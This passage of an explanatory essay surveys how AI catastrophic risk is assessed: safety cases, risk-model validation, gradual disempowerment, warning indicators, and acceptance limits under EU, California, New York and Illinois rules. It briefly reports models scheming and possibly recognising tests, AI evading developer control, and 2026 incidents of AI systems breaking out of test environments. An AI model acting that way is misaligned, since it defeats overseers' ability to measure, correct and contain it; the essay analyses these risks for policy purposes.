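A developer still has to use evidence like this to make a decision. One way is to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. The developer starts with a claim, such as "this model will not help anyone build a chemical weapon", divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each one and the reasoning that connects them. Critics can then challenge a specific step in the argument.

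*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises how AI researchers have adapted the safety case. In aviation, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the aircraft goes out of service. In the AI versions, which mostly concern the decision to deploy, the argument is that a finished model is safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues compare this with calling a plane safe because it didn't crash during testing. They think a safety case should also cover earlier decisions, such as what to leave out of the training data, and later ones, such as how to monitor the model in use.

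The criticism is more serious when models can recognise tests. If a developer removes information about chemical weapons before training, the evidence of reduced risk doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests. As another example of risk reduction, Feakins and colleagues cite a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research used to cut scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Those rates were measured in tests, so some of the drop could be due to the model getting better at recognising them.

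AI developers can borrow only so much from aviation, because an aircraft engineer can usually explain why a stronger part makes a crash less likely, while AI developers often can't predict what a change in training will do. A complete record of their decisions would make a safety case easier to check, but they still wouldn't understand the effects of those changes well enough to predict them. Jackson and colleagues add that safety cases are not meant to cover every risk or to calculate likelihoods, and suggest including risk models in the evidence for a safety case.

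### How could anyone validate a risk model?

The standard way to check a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, as insurers do with flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model of AI catastrophes can't be shown to be valid without comparing it with outcomes, but the model is built to prevent those outcomes.

Ord and colleagues suggest checking a model against smaller, more common disasters. If a model predicts ten minor incidents a year and only two occur, the model is probably wrong, since a correct model would see two or fewer in only about 0.3 per cent of years. But a model can pass this check and still be wrong about the largest disasters. Suppose two models both predict one incident a year with at least 10 deaths. In one, incidents become ten times rarer for each tenfold increase in deaths, and in the other they become a hundred times rarer. The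 first predicts a disaster with at least 10 million deaths once in a million years, and the second predicts one once in a trillion years. Four years without an incident that killed at least 100 people would hardly help to choose between them, since this has a 67 per cent chance of happening under the first model and a 96 per cent chance under the second.

Comparisons with the past are also becoming harder. To measure what AI adds to cybercrime, modellers need to know what criminals would achieve without it. Jackson and colleagues expect that baseline to become unreliable as AI spreads into ordinary criminal work, perhaps leaving uplift trials as the only way to measure the difference.

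They propose some partial substitutes. In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller varies one input at a time to see how much the result changes. If doubling the number of attackers changes the ranking of safeguards, that number needs better evidence. Reviewers can validate a single part of a model, such as the success rate of phishing. Several teams can also build separate models. Two models may give different estimates of yearly damage but both show that one safeguard works better than another, which can be enough for a decision. Agreement between models is less reassuring if the teams questioned the same experts or relied on the same tests, because their models will share the same mistakes.

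### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI is advancing quickly and evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

In a hypothetical case, a government can take a precaution against a possible danger now or wait three years for better evidence. If the danger is real, it carries a 0.5 per cent chance each year of a $10 trillion disaster, and the precaution would halve that chance at a cost of $5 billion a year. Over three years, the precaution would cost $15 billion and, if the danger is real, prevent about $75 billion in expected harm. It is therefore worth taking immediately if the government thinks the danger is more than 20 per cent likely to be real, which requires far less than conclusive evidence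 but more than a bare possibility.

The calculation changes if a bad rule would be hard to repeal, because its cost would continue after the three years. A rule that expires unless new evidence supports it reduces that cost. Uuk and colleagues recommend responding to weak evidence by gathering more, for example through independent risk assessments and incident reporting. They also think regulators should not demand the same standard of proof for loss of control as for risks with simpler causes. Relaxing the standard is reasonable where better evidence would require a dangerous experiment, but not where researchers could get it safely and haven't tried.

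## Slow damage to institutions

Risk registers and severity scales mostly score events, such as a pandemic or a cyberattack. AI could damage courts, elections or labour markets over decades without any single event to score. Two accounts explain how such damage could end in an existential catastrophe. Governments have begun to study this kind of damage, but there is no agreed way to measure how far it has gone or to estimate how likely it is to continue.

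### No first day

Chin analyses gradual loss of control as a hazard (AI with general abilities), an event (AI displaces human labour) and a consequence (people lose their autonomy). Displacement is awkward to treat as a single event, because it happens at thousands of employers over many years and has no clear start. General abilities are also awkward to treat as a hazard, because customers want them. Chin concludes that much of the risk management has to come later, in how society absorbs the technology.

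Repeated assessments can also miss a slow loss. Suppose that each year a country's courts lose 2 per cent of their remaining capacity to decide cases without AI. Over a five-year assessment period they lose just under 10 per cent, which an assessor might score as minor. The next assessment measures from the new, lower level, so the loss again looks minor. After 30 years the courts have lost about 45 per cent of their original capacity, although the loss measured in each assessment was under 10 per cent.

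An assessor could avoid this by comparing every result with a fixed year. But people would still disagree about what the courts would have been like without AI, because budget cuts, population growth and new laws also affect them.

The damage may also become visible only when it is hard to repair. If law firms use AI instead of hiring trainees, their work may not suffer for years. But a country that draws its judges from lawyers with 20 years' experience will run short of candidates 20 years later, and will need another 20 years to train more.

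### Disempowerment without a takeover

In Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the danger is that states and firms stop needing people. No AI system has to plan a takeover. The argument has six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human labour and thinking.
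3. If AI replaces that labour and thinking, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Damage to one system spreads to the others.
6. If all of them drift away from human interests together, people will end up unable to command resources or influence events, which would be an existential catastrophe.

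Economies and governments depend on people. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the US economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of its income for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue as a preview of what could happen if this dependence weakened, since these states rely less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

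Many societies have treated large groups of people terribly, so someone could dispute the starting point. Kulveit and colleagues accept this history but reply that those societies still needed people, which limited how bad things could get before the system collapsed.

The claim that states respond to people because they need their labour has obvious counterexamples. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a responsive democracy, and retired people do little paid work but have a lot of political influence. These cases show that voting can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need, but they don't show what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and pensioners live among workers whose cooperation the state still requires.

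Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work, including any new jobs that appear, whereas earlier machines took over narrow tasks. This is their answer to economists' frequent objection that earlier machines created new work for the people they replaced. If AI takes over that work, people might live on income from shares instead of wages, but ownership may not protect them for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its strong initial position.

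The fourth premise leaves out the possibility that people will use AI to correct bad incentives. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates to represent ordinary people's interests. Whether this would be enough depends partly on whether ordinary people could afford delegates as capable as those of large companies.

Checks and balances may keep damage from spreading, since governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply that harmful influence can spread through the same channels, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they can still buy food, but they now rely on a state that no longer needs them.

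Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the final step. He argues that gradual accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In real societies, people notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. This is a strong objection to treating disempowerment as the default outcome, but a weaker reason for calm, because opposition might come too late or be destructive itself. Jedlička expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could be enough to cause a social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity. Kulveit and colleagues also partly answer the objection by arguing that firms and countries that refuse to replace people with AI may lose to those that replace them.

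Even if the argument succeeds, the severity is hard to score. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay healthy and grow richer but lose their say over what the economy and the state do. A scale based on deaths, income or years of healthy life would show no harm. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. The same scale would show that harm, but by then people might have no power to change it.

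### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is one of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Some definitions of existential catastrophe exclude the second route. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, takes a catastrophe to be a single decisive event, not a combination of events that is bad in total.

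Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. Years of manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, unemployment and rights violations have worn down trust and stability. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets collapse, disinformation prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The damage an attack does depends on the condition society is in when it happens. Suppose a country can absorb any shock smaller than 100 units, and a shock of 60 arrives about once a decade. If the country's resilience falls by 5 per cent a year, after ten years it can no longer absorb a shock of 60. An assessor who studied only the shocks would miss this decline.

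One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of how quickly a local crisis can become global. The pandemic is evidence that damage spreads, but not that it would be permanent, since most economies recovered. Chin's precedent for gradual loss of control, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, has the same limitation. Traders had handed their work to algorithms over years, and automated trading then helped to erase almost $1 trillion from the value of US shares in minutes, but prices rebounded in less than half an hour.

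The two accounts also imply different warning signs. Kasirzadeh's story includes economic instability long before the collapse, while relative disempowerment could happen during a boom. A government that watched economic growth might therefore get some warning of a collapse but be falsely reassured about disempowerment.

### Indicators with trigger values

One way to assess a slow risk is to choose a quantity, record its present level, and announce in advance what level will prompt action. For example, a government might promise an inquiry if workers' share of national income stayed below 55 per cent for three years. This commitment makes it harder for officials to explain away each small change.

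For AI, this method has produced lists of things to measure, but few agreed values. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of economic output that comes from AI, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much popular culture people still create. They also suggest tracking how complicated laws have become, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. They leave the tipping points as an open question, and Kasirzadeh also leaves threshold values aside.

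Setting the trigger values involves a compromise between false alarms and late ones. If a government watched 20 independent indicators, and each had a 5 per cent chance a year of crossing its trigger by accident, the chance of at least one false alarm in any given year would be 64 per cent. Requiring three indicators to cross in the same year would reduce this to about 7.5 per cent, but the government would miss a real problem that affected only two.

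### Scenarios and the UK's chronic risks

A scenario exercise describes several plausible futures and asks how a policy would perform in each. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates scenarios that the office first developed in 2023. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the five scenarios range from slow progress with less disruption than expected to a take-off that brings strong growth, widespread loss of jobs and severe risks. Officials can use them to find policies that fail in several futures. However, 2030 is too soon to show some slow damage, since a policy could work in all five scenarios and still contribute to a loss that appears in 2045.

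The UK government looks further ahead in its Chronic Risks Analysis. It judged that conventional probability-based assessments are less effective for chronic risks because these risks are systemic and long-lasting. Instead, officials gathered evidence, held workshops about possible futures, and mapped which risks could make others worse. The analysis also includes a procedure that organisations can use to explore chronic risks themselves. They pick several risks, write a story in which the risks combine, trace the consequences, which may extend 20 years or more, and choose their three most important responses.

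For AI, this produced a description of current evidence, vulnerabilities, possible safeguards and uncertainties. One observation is that automation could reduce income tax receipts. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same change weakens a government's reason to listen to its citizens, but the British analysis covers it as an economic problem. The AI entry has no score for likelihood or impact, so a minister can't use it to decide whether AI deserves more money than antimicrobial resistance, another of the 26 risks. This is a disadvantage of dropping probabilities, although invented scores would have been worse.

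### Stress tests and contagion

Bank regulators supply the missing event with a stress test. They imagine a severe recession, estimate each bank's losses, and check whether it would still have enough capital. To measure contagion, they also follow losses from one bank to the next. Suppose Bank A fails while owing £6 billion to Bank B, which has only £5 billion of capital. Bank B fails too, and can't repay the £4 billion it owes Bank C. Bank C has £5 billion of capital and survives, but another loss of just over £1 billion would make it fail too. A regulator who examined Bank C alone could easily miss this risk.

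The same idea could work for a public office that relies on AI. Suppose an office decides 1,000 benefit claims a day and once had 100 staff who could each decide 10. It now uses AI for most claims and has kept 30 staff. If the AI service stopped for 20 working days, the staff could decide only 300 claims a day, and 14,000 people would be left waiting by the end. Repeating the test every year would show the office losing its ability to manage without AI, even if nothing had yet gone wrong.

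A contagion test would also account for the risk that many offices could fail together. According to the Chronic Risks Analysis, two companies had 70 to 90 per cent of the UK cloud computing market in 2023, so ten public bodies with separate AI systems might all depend on the same supplier.

Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that would monitor different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators track systemic risk, along with computer simulations of how AI-related harms interact. These remain proposals, and the simulations will be harder to build than those for banks, because there is no equivalent of a bank's accounts for measuring how much a loss of trust in newspapers weakens the courts. Such simulations are therefore more promising for measurable services than for shared beliefs.

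### The jobs of young workers

Employment is one of the few possible indicators with good data. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

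The 19 per cent figure is the gap between young workers' employment in exposed jobs and in other jobs, not the share who lost their jobs. The gap would have been the same if exposed jobs had stayed level while the others grew by 23.5 per cent. Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9 per cent, and employers mostly hired fewer people rather than dismissing more. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

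Suppose a government had promised to act when the gap reached 10 per cent. Whether it had to act would depend on which of the study's measurements it used:

| Measurement of the gap, ages 22–25 | Result | Trigger reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll records, two most exposed groups against the other three | 19% | Yes |
| Payroll records, most exposed group against the least exposed | 18 points | Yes |
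| The same, adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation | 9 points | No |
| Payroll records for 2022–2024, most exposed against least | 13.2 points | Yes |
| Census Bureau survey for 2022–2024, most exposed against least | 2.2 points | No |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, but it isn't clear that the adjustment should be made. Graduates may have fared badly in recent years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, and the adjustment would then remove an effect that AI didn't cause. But AI may be best at replacing the knowledge people learn at university, and adjusting for education would then hide part of AI's effect. The Census survey's result is small enough to be chance, with a range from a gap of 5.5 points to a lead of 1.1 points. ADP's records also over-represent large firms and exposed occupations.

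The size of the decline also depends on the baseline. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, so their relative position has fallen by about 30 points since mid-2020 but only about 17 since 2018–2019. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped in late 2022, when the boom had been reversed, but the decline continued for more than three years. They also found that the decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Their evidence makes AI a plausible cause, but they call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have shown causation.

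Results from other research vary. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, mentions similar effects on the hiring of young people in the US and the UK. But according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that the link between AI exposure and employment becomes much weaker after allowing for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to the payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in young people's share of new hires.

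A relative gap also doesn't measure a decline that affects every occupation equally. If employment fell by 15 per cent in every occupation, the gap would be zero. Hiring rates in the payroll records have fallen since 2022 at all levels of exposure to AI.

Even with a perfect measurement, people could still disagree about the larger risk. Suppose one person gives a 20 per cent chance to a future in which AI replaces most human labour, and another gives it 2 per cent. Both think there is an 80 per cent chance of seeing a gap this large if that future is coming, and a 40 per cent chance if technological change is ordinary. On seeing it, the first should raise the estimate to 33 per cent and the second to about 4 per cent, so their estimates would still differ by a factor of about eight. To conclude that lost jobs would lead to gradual disempowerment, they would also have to agree that governments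 stop listening to people whose labour they don't need, which employment data can't show.

### Testing the methods on concentration of power

AI could help a company, a government or a small group gain power that nobody else can check. The experts in the MIT study gave power centralization an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. Power centralization is a useful test of these methods because a slow build-up of power could end in a sudden seizure.

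The Chronic Risks Analysis warns, in its entry on the dominance of global technology companies, that a few companies could threaten to leave the country unless governments lower taxes and relax rules. Market share is the easiest indicator of this dominance, but it is a poor measure of political control. Two companies could share 90 per cent of a market and obey every law, while a government with no commercial power could use AI to watch its opponents.

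A better indicator might be how many people have to cooperate in an abuse of power. Suppose an illegal seizure of power needs 10,000 soldiers and officials, and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the plan. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.005 per cent. If AI systems do most of the tasks and only 100 people are needed, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. Real conspirators choose loyal people and influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but the example shows how replacing officials with obedient machines could remove a safeguard that isn't written into any constitution. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about soldiers. However, a government is unlikely to publish how many of its security forces' tasks no longer need a person's consent.

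Scenarios and stress tests can examine institutional weaknesses more directly. Participants could suppose that a leader orders officials to ignore an election result, then work out who could refuse, which systems would carry out the order anyway, and whether a court could stop them. This would reveal specific weaknesses, such as a surveillance system that one minister can control alone, but not how likely such an order is.

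With all these methods, it is hard to decide who should do the assessing. The Chronic Risks Analysis covers powerful companies and hostile foreign states, but none of its 26 risks is abuse of power by the UK's own government. Ministers would have a conflict of interest if they assessed that risk, because they would be judging their own government. A parliament, court or independent auditor would be a better choice, provided it doesn't rely on the government for all its information.

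### Are such risks too vague to score?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that accumulated harms are too complex to track or predict, and replies that accounting for this complexity is an advantage because it makes the picture more realistic. That answer is insufficient because a realistic account can still be useless for making decisions. People can also put a number on a vague risk without making it clearer. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gives a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, and places four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040. His estimate specifies an outcome and dates, but outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 50 per cent any more easily than they can for other personal estimates.

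The objection is strongest when every outcome seems to fit the theory. If a recession is a sign of accumulative collapse and a boom is a sign of relative disempowerment, no economic outcome can count against both. Supporters should therefore name results that would change their minds. For example, if AI did most of the work in several countries for 20 years, and elections there still changed how governments taxed, spent and used force, that would be strong evidence against the claim that states listen only to people they need.

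Assessors can also compare how long a loss would take to reverse with how much warning an indicator would give, which doesn't require estimating any probability. If a country needs 15 years to train new judges and would have five years' warning of a shortage, waiting for the warning would leave it with too few judges for about ten years, so it should keep training some now. If a ministry could replace a faulty chatbot in a month, it can wait for evidence of harm. A government can use this comparison to identify the human skills and powers it must keep while it is uncertain whether humanity will lose control of its institutions, though the comparison won't resolve that uncertainty.

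## How much risk is acceptable

Deciding whether a company should release a model requires both an estimate of the risk and a judgement about how much risk is tolerable. A rule that fixes the tolerable level in advance is called an acceptance criterion. In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation chooses its criteria while planning an assessment, before estimating any risks. The order matters because a company that has already paid for a new model has a strong incentive to find the estimated risk acceptable.

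### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews the limits regulators use in other dangerous industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, airlines flying 50 million hours a year would have one such failure about every 20 years.

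The British nuclear regulator uses two limits for the risk that a plant kills a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator has to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

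Suppose a regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, and a safeguard that costs £5 million would prevent one expected death. The safeguard would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the operator would probably still have to install it, because a cost of two and a half times the benefit is hardly gross disproportion. A £200 million safeguard with the same benefit would be excessive. Somewhere between those figures the answer becomes a matter of opinion, and critics say the rule is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. The rule is also harder to apply to AI because developers often don't know how much risk a safeguard removes.

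Many regulators limit one person's risk of death to one in a million a year. That limit is of little use for a global catastrophe because it doesn't account for how many people die at once. If AI had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people, each person's risk would be exactly at the limit. The risk would be the same if AI killed 8,000 people every year in separate accidents. Regulators therefore often add a societal limit, which applies to single events that kill many people.

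### From a thousand deaths to a million

A societal limit is usually a line on an F–N diagram. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of events that kill at least N people. The line slopes downwards, so the more people an event would kill, the rarer it has to be.

Official limits on risk can differ by a factor of 100,000. For an event that kills 1,000 people, British safety authorities treat a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable in the transport of dangerous substances, and 1 in a million a year as acceptable. For tunnels and fixed installations, the Swiss environment office sets the same two limits at 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion a year.

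Extending the British limit to an event that kills a million people requires choosing how much rarer a deadlier event must be. If an event with 1,000 times as many deaths must be 1,000 times as rare, the risk becomes unacceptable at 1 in 10 million a year. A regulator especially averse to huge disasters might require it to be a million times as rare, which lowers the limit to 1 in 10 billion a year. The table compares the looser limit with published estimates for AI, converted to yearly figures by spreading each estimate evenly over the years it covers.

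| Estimate | As published | Chance per year | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | 490 |
| Standing panel's experts, over 10% of humanity killed, slow AI progress | 0.08% by 2030 | 1 in 5,600 | 1,800 |
| Tournament's AI experts, extinction | 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 3,900 |
| Evan Hubinger, extinction | Over 10% within a decade | 1 in 95 | 105,000 |

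All four events would kill far more than a million people, so anyone who accepts one of these estimates must put the chance that AI kills a million or more people at least as high as that estimate. The true multiples would therefore be larger.

The comparison is unfair to AI in other ways. The British limit covers one activity in one country, while the forecasts cover every AI developer worldwide. AI's benefits may also be much greater than those of transporting chemicals, and Koessler and colleagues accept that greater benefits can justify a looser limit. But if regulators set a worldwide limit 100 times the British one, the superforecasters' figure would still be almost five times that limit. Unless these forecasters overestimate the danger several hundredfold, AI already exposes people to more risk than British regulators would allow from transporting chemicals.

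Some regulators have based limits on the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving. This is a poor guide for AI, since drivers choose to drive and get the benefit themselves, whereas most people who would die in an AI-assisted pandemic would have had no say. Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries, but maritime regulators tried to calculate theirs. They estimated how much economic benefit society receives from aviation for each death, using airlines' revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. An AI company's revenue would be a worse measure of benefit, because it leaves out much of the value of scientific discoveries.

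### What the law requires

The main AI laws require developers to assess catastrophic risks but do not give a maximum acceptable probability. In the EU, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The text of that chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out a procedure with these main steps:

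1. Identification: the company lists the systemic risks its model could pose, including the four that the Code specifies, and writes scenarios for each.
2. Modelling: it works out how each risk could lead to harm, using methods that are at least state of the art.
3. Estimation: it estimates the probability and severity of the harm, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate".
4. Acceptance: it compares the results with its own criteria, leaves a safety margin for possible errors, and goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable.

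If a risk is not acceptable, the company must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting the model, then repeat the assessment. For the four specified risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached. Before release, the company must also send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification and say what would make it invalid.

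The EU's Code of Practice leaves the acceptable level of risk to the developer. Suppose two companies each estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that their model will help to kill 10,000 people. One company's criteria allow a chance of 1 in 500, and the other's allow 1 in 5,000. Only the first can release its model, although both have followed the Code's procedure. The AI Office could challenge the first company's justification, but the Code contains no figure to judge it against. The procedure does limit companies' discretion somewhat. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that they have to decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, instead of deciding around the time of release.

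California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

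- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes small frauds, even if together they cost billions of dollars. It might also exclude a cyberattack in which a criminal gang closely supervised an AI system, however great the damage. Information that a model provides doesn't count if people can find it in much the same form elsewhere, so the law includes a kind of marginal risk test.

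SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely, since "material" could mean 1 per cent or 0.001 per cent. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes their own thresholds, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They can change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, as the EU's Code does, but it lacks the Code's general rule that a developer may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable.

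ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's critique, objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. The law does support enforcement by protecting whistleblowers and prohibiting materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But a developer can comply with that prohibition by truthfully describing a risk that most people would find unacceptable.

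According to Jackson and colleagues, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms, such as automated crime and AI-assisted biological weapons, and to report critical incidents. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither the publishing requirement nor the reporting requirement sets a maximum probability of harm, so here too the developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

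Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, partly answers ARI's objection. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it that month as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors can check whether a company keeps its promises without relying on leaks. But if a company has promised only to keep the risk below 5 per cent, a clean audit doesn't show that 5 per cent is acceptable.

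### Limits that developers don't choose

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to set limits on risk. One such limit might be that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a stated number of percentage points. The limit would apply to harm instead of the model's abilities, and regulators could set it at the same level for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would measure the added risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

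A developer could use the limit to set its capability thresholds. Suppose the limit for AI-assisted attacks that kill at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10,000 a year, and two groups attempt such an attack each year. Each attempt must then have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of success. Specialists would estimate which AI capabilities would raise the chance above that level, and the developer would set its thresholds just below them.

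The main objection to a strict limit on risk is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Such a limit also gives companies a reason to estimate low. If a company multiplies four uncertain quantities and lowers each by a third, the result falls to about a fifth of the original, yet an outsider might find each figure plausible. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor estimate each step of an attack, which would make it harder for anyone to skew the result. They recommend that, for now, limits inform decisions without determining them. For example, exceeding a limit could oblige a company to tell its board or regulator, or to run more tests.

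A regulator also has to decide which harms count. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit could cover harm to users and harm by criminals but exclude indirect effects, such as harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. That makes the limit workable, but it again leaves out most slow damage to institutions. The regulator has to choose a period too, since a limit on harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapon that takes terrorists three years to develop.

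When each company has its own risk limit, the total risk to society can grow with the number of companies. If ten developers are each allowed to impose an independent risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the public faces a total risk of almost 1 in 1,000. American rocket regulators had a similar choice between separate and combined limits. They used to apply a limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers from a launch (debris, toxic gas and blast), but replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. An AI regulator could set a combined limit for all developers, but would then have to decide how to divide it among them and whether new companies would get a share.

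*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes several levels of risk, each with its own safeguards. It describes a tier as an "X% chance of Y harm". For example, an 85 per cent chance of fairly minor harm might be acceptable but a 95 per cent chance might not, and a 1 per cent chance of serious harm might be acceptable but a 5 per cent chance might not. Each tier would have a buffer for measurement error. For instance, if the limit were 1 per cent and an estimate could easily be three times too low, a model with an estimated risk above 0.33 per cent would go into the higher tier.

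Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to attach safeguards to tiers. Under a risk budget, a company can choose any combination of safeguards that lowers the risk enough, which encourages it to find cheaper ones. Alternatively, a regulator can require particular safeguards, such as strong protection against model theft, whatever they cost. A budget works only if someone can measure how much each safeguard lowers the risk, so for now it is probably better to require safeguards whose value is clear.

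For harms that are hard to quantify, such as loss of control, the top tier could be a complete scenario and the lower tiers partial versions of it. The incidents in which AI systems broke out of test environments in 2026 would already put some developers above the lowest tier, but the regulator would still not know how close those systems were to the top tier.

Another difficulty is deciding how to account for benefits. Caputo and colleagues think regulators should eventually weigh benefits against harms, but should concentrate on harms until they can measure both. This could hurt patients if it delayed a model that would have helped to cure a disease. However, it is hard to predict how much any one model will contribute to a cure, and a company could use a vague promise of future medicines to excuse almost any risk.

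### Absolute prohibitions

Some people consider certain risks intolerable and would prohibit them outright instead of trying to manage them. Jackson and colleagues trace this approach to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. The EU's AI Act already bans some uses of AI as an "unacceptable risk", and an international campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, advocates clear and verifiable limits that apply everywhere.

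Jackson and colleagues object that most proposed red lines for AI are too vague to enforce consistently. For example, a ban on giving makers of biological weapons "meaningful uplift" addresses the right danger, but two testers could disagree about whether a model has violated it. Replacing "meaningful uplift" with a probability would make the ban more exact, but would also turn it from a prohibition back into a limit on risk.

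A ban on any chance of extinction would forbid nearly all AI development, because no developer can prove that the chance is zero. Banning an action, such as connecting an AI system to the controls for nuclear weapons, is more practical because inspectors can check for the connection without knowing how likely the system is to use the weapons.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of the remaining risk. The paper recommends both for AI. It suggests one arrangement in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with preset limits. Guarantees are harder to provide than estimates because developers don't understand today's systems well enough to prove what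 those systems will never do. The paper therefore calls for research into AI whose safety people can verify mathematically. Until such AI exists, developers can guarantee more about their own conduct, such as not connecting a system to the internet, than about how the system will behave.

### When estimates differ a hundredfold

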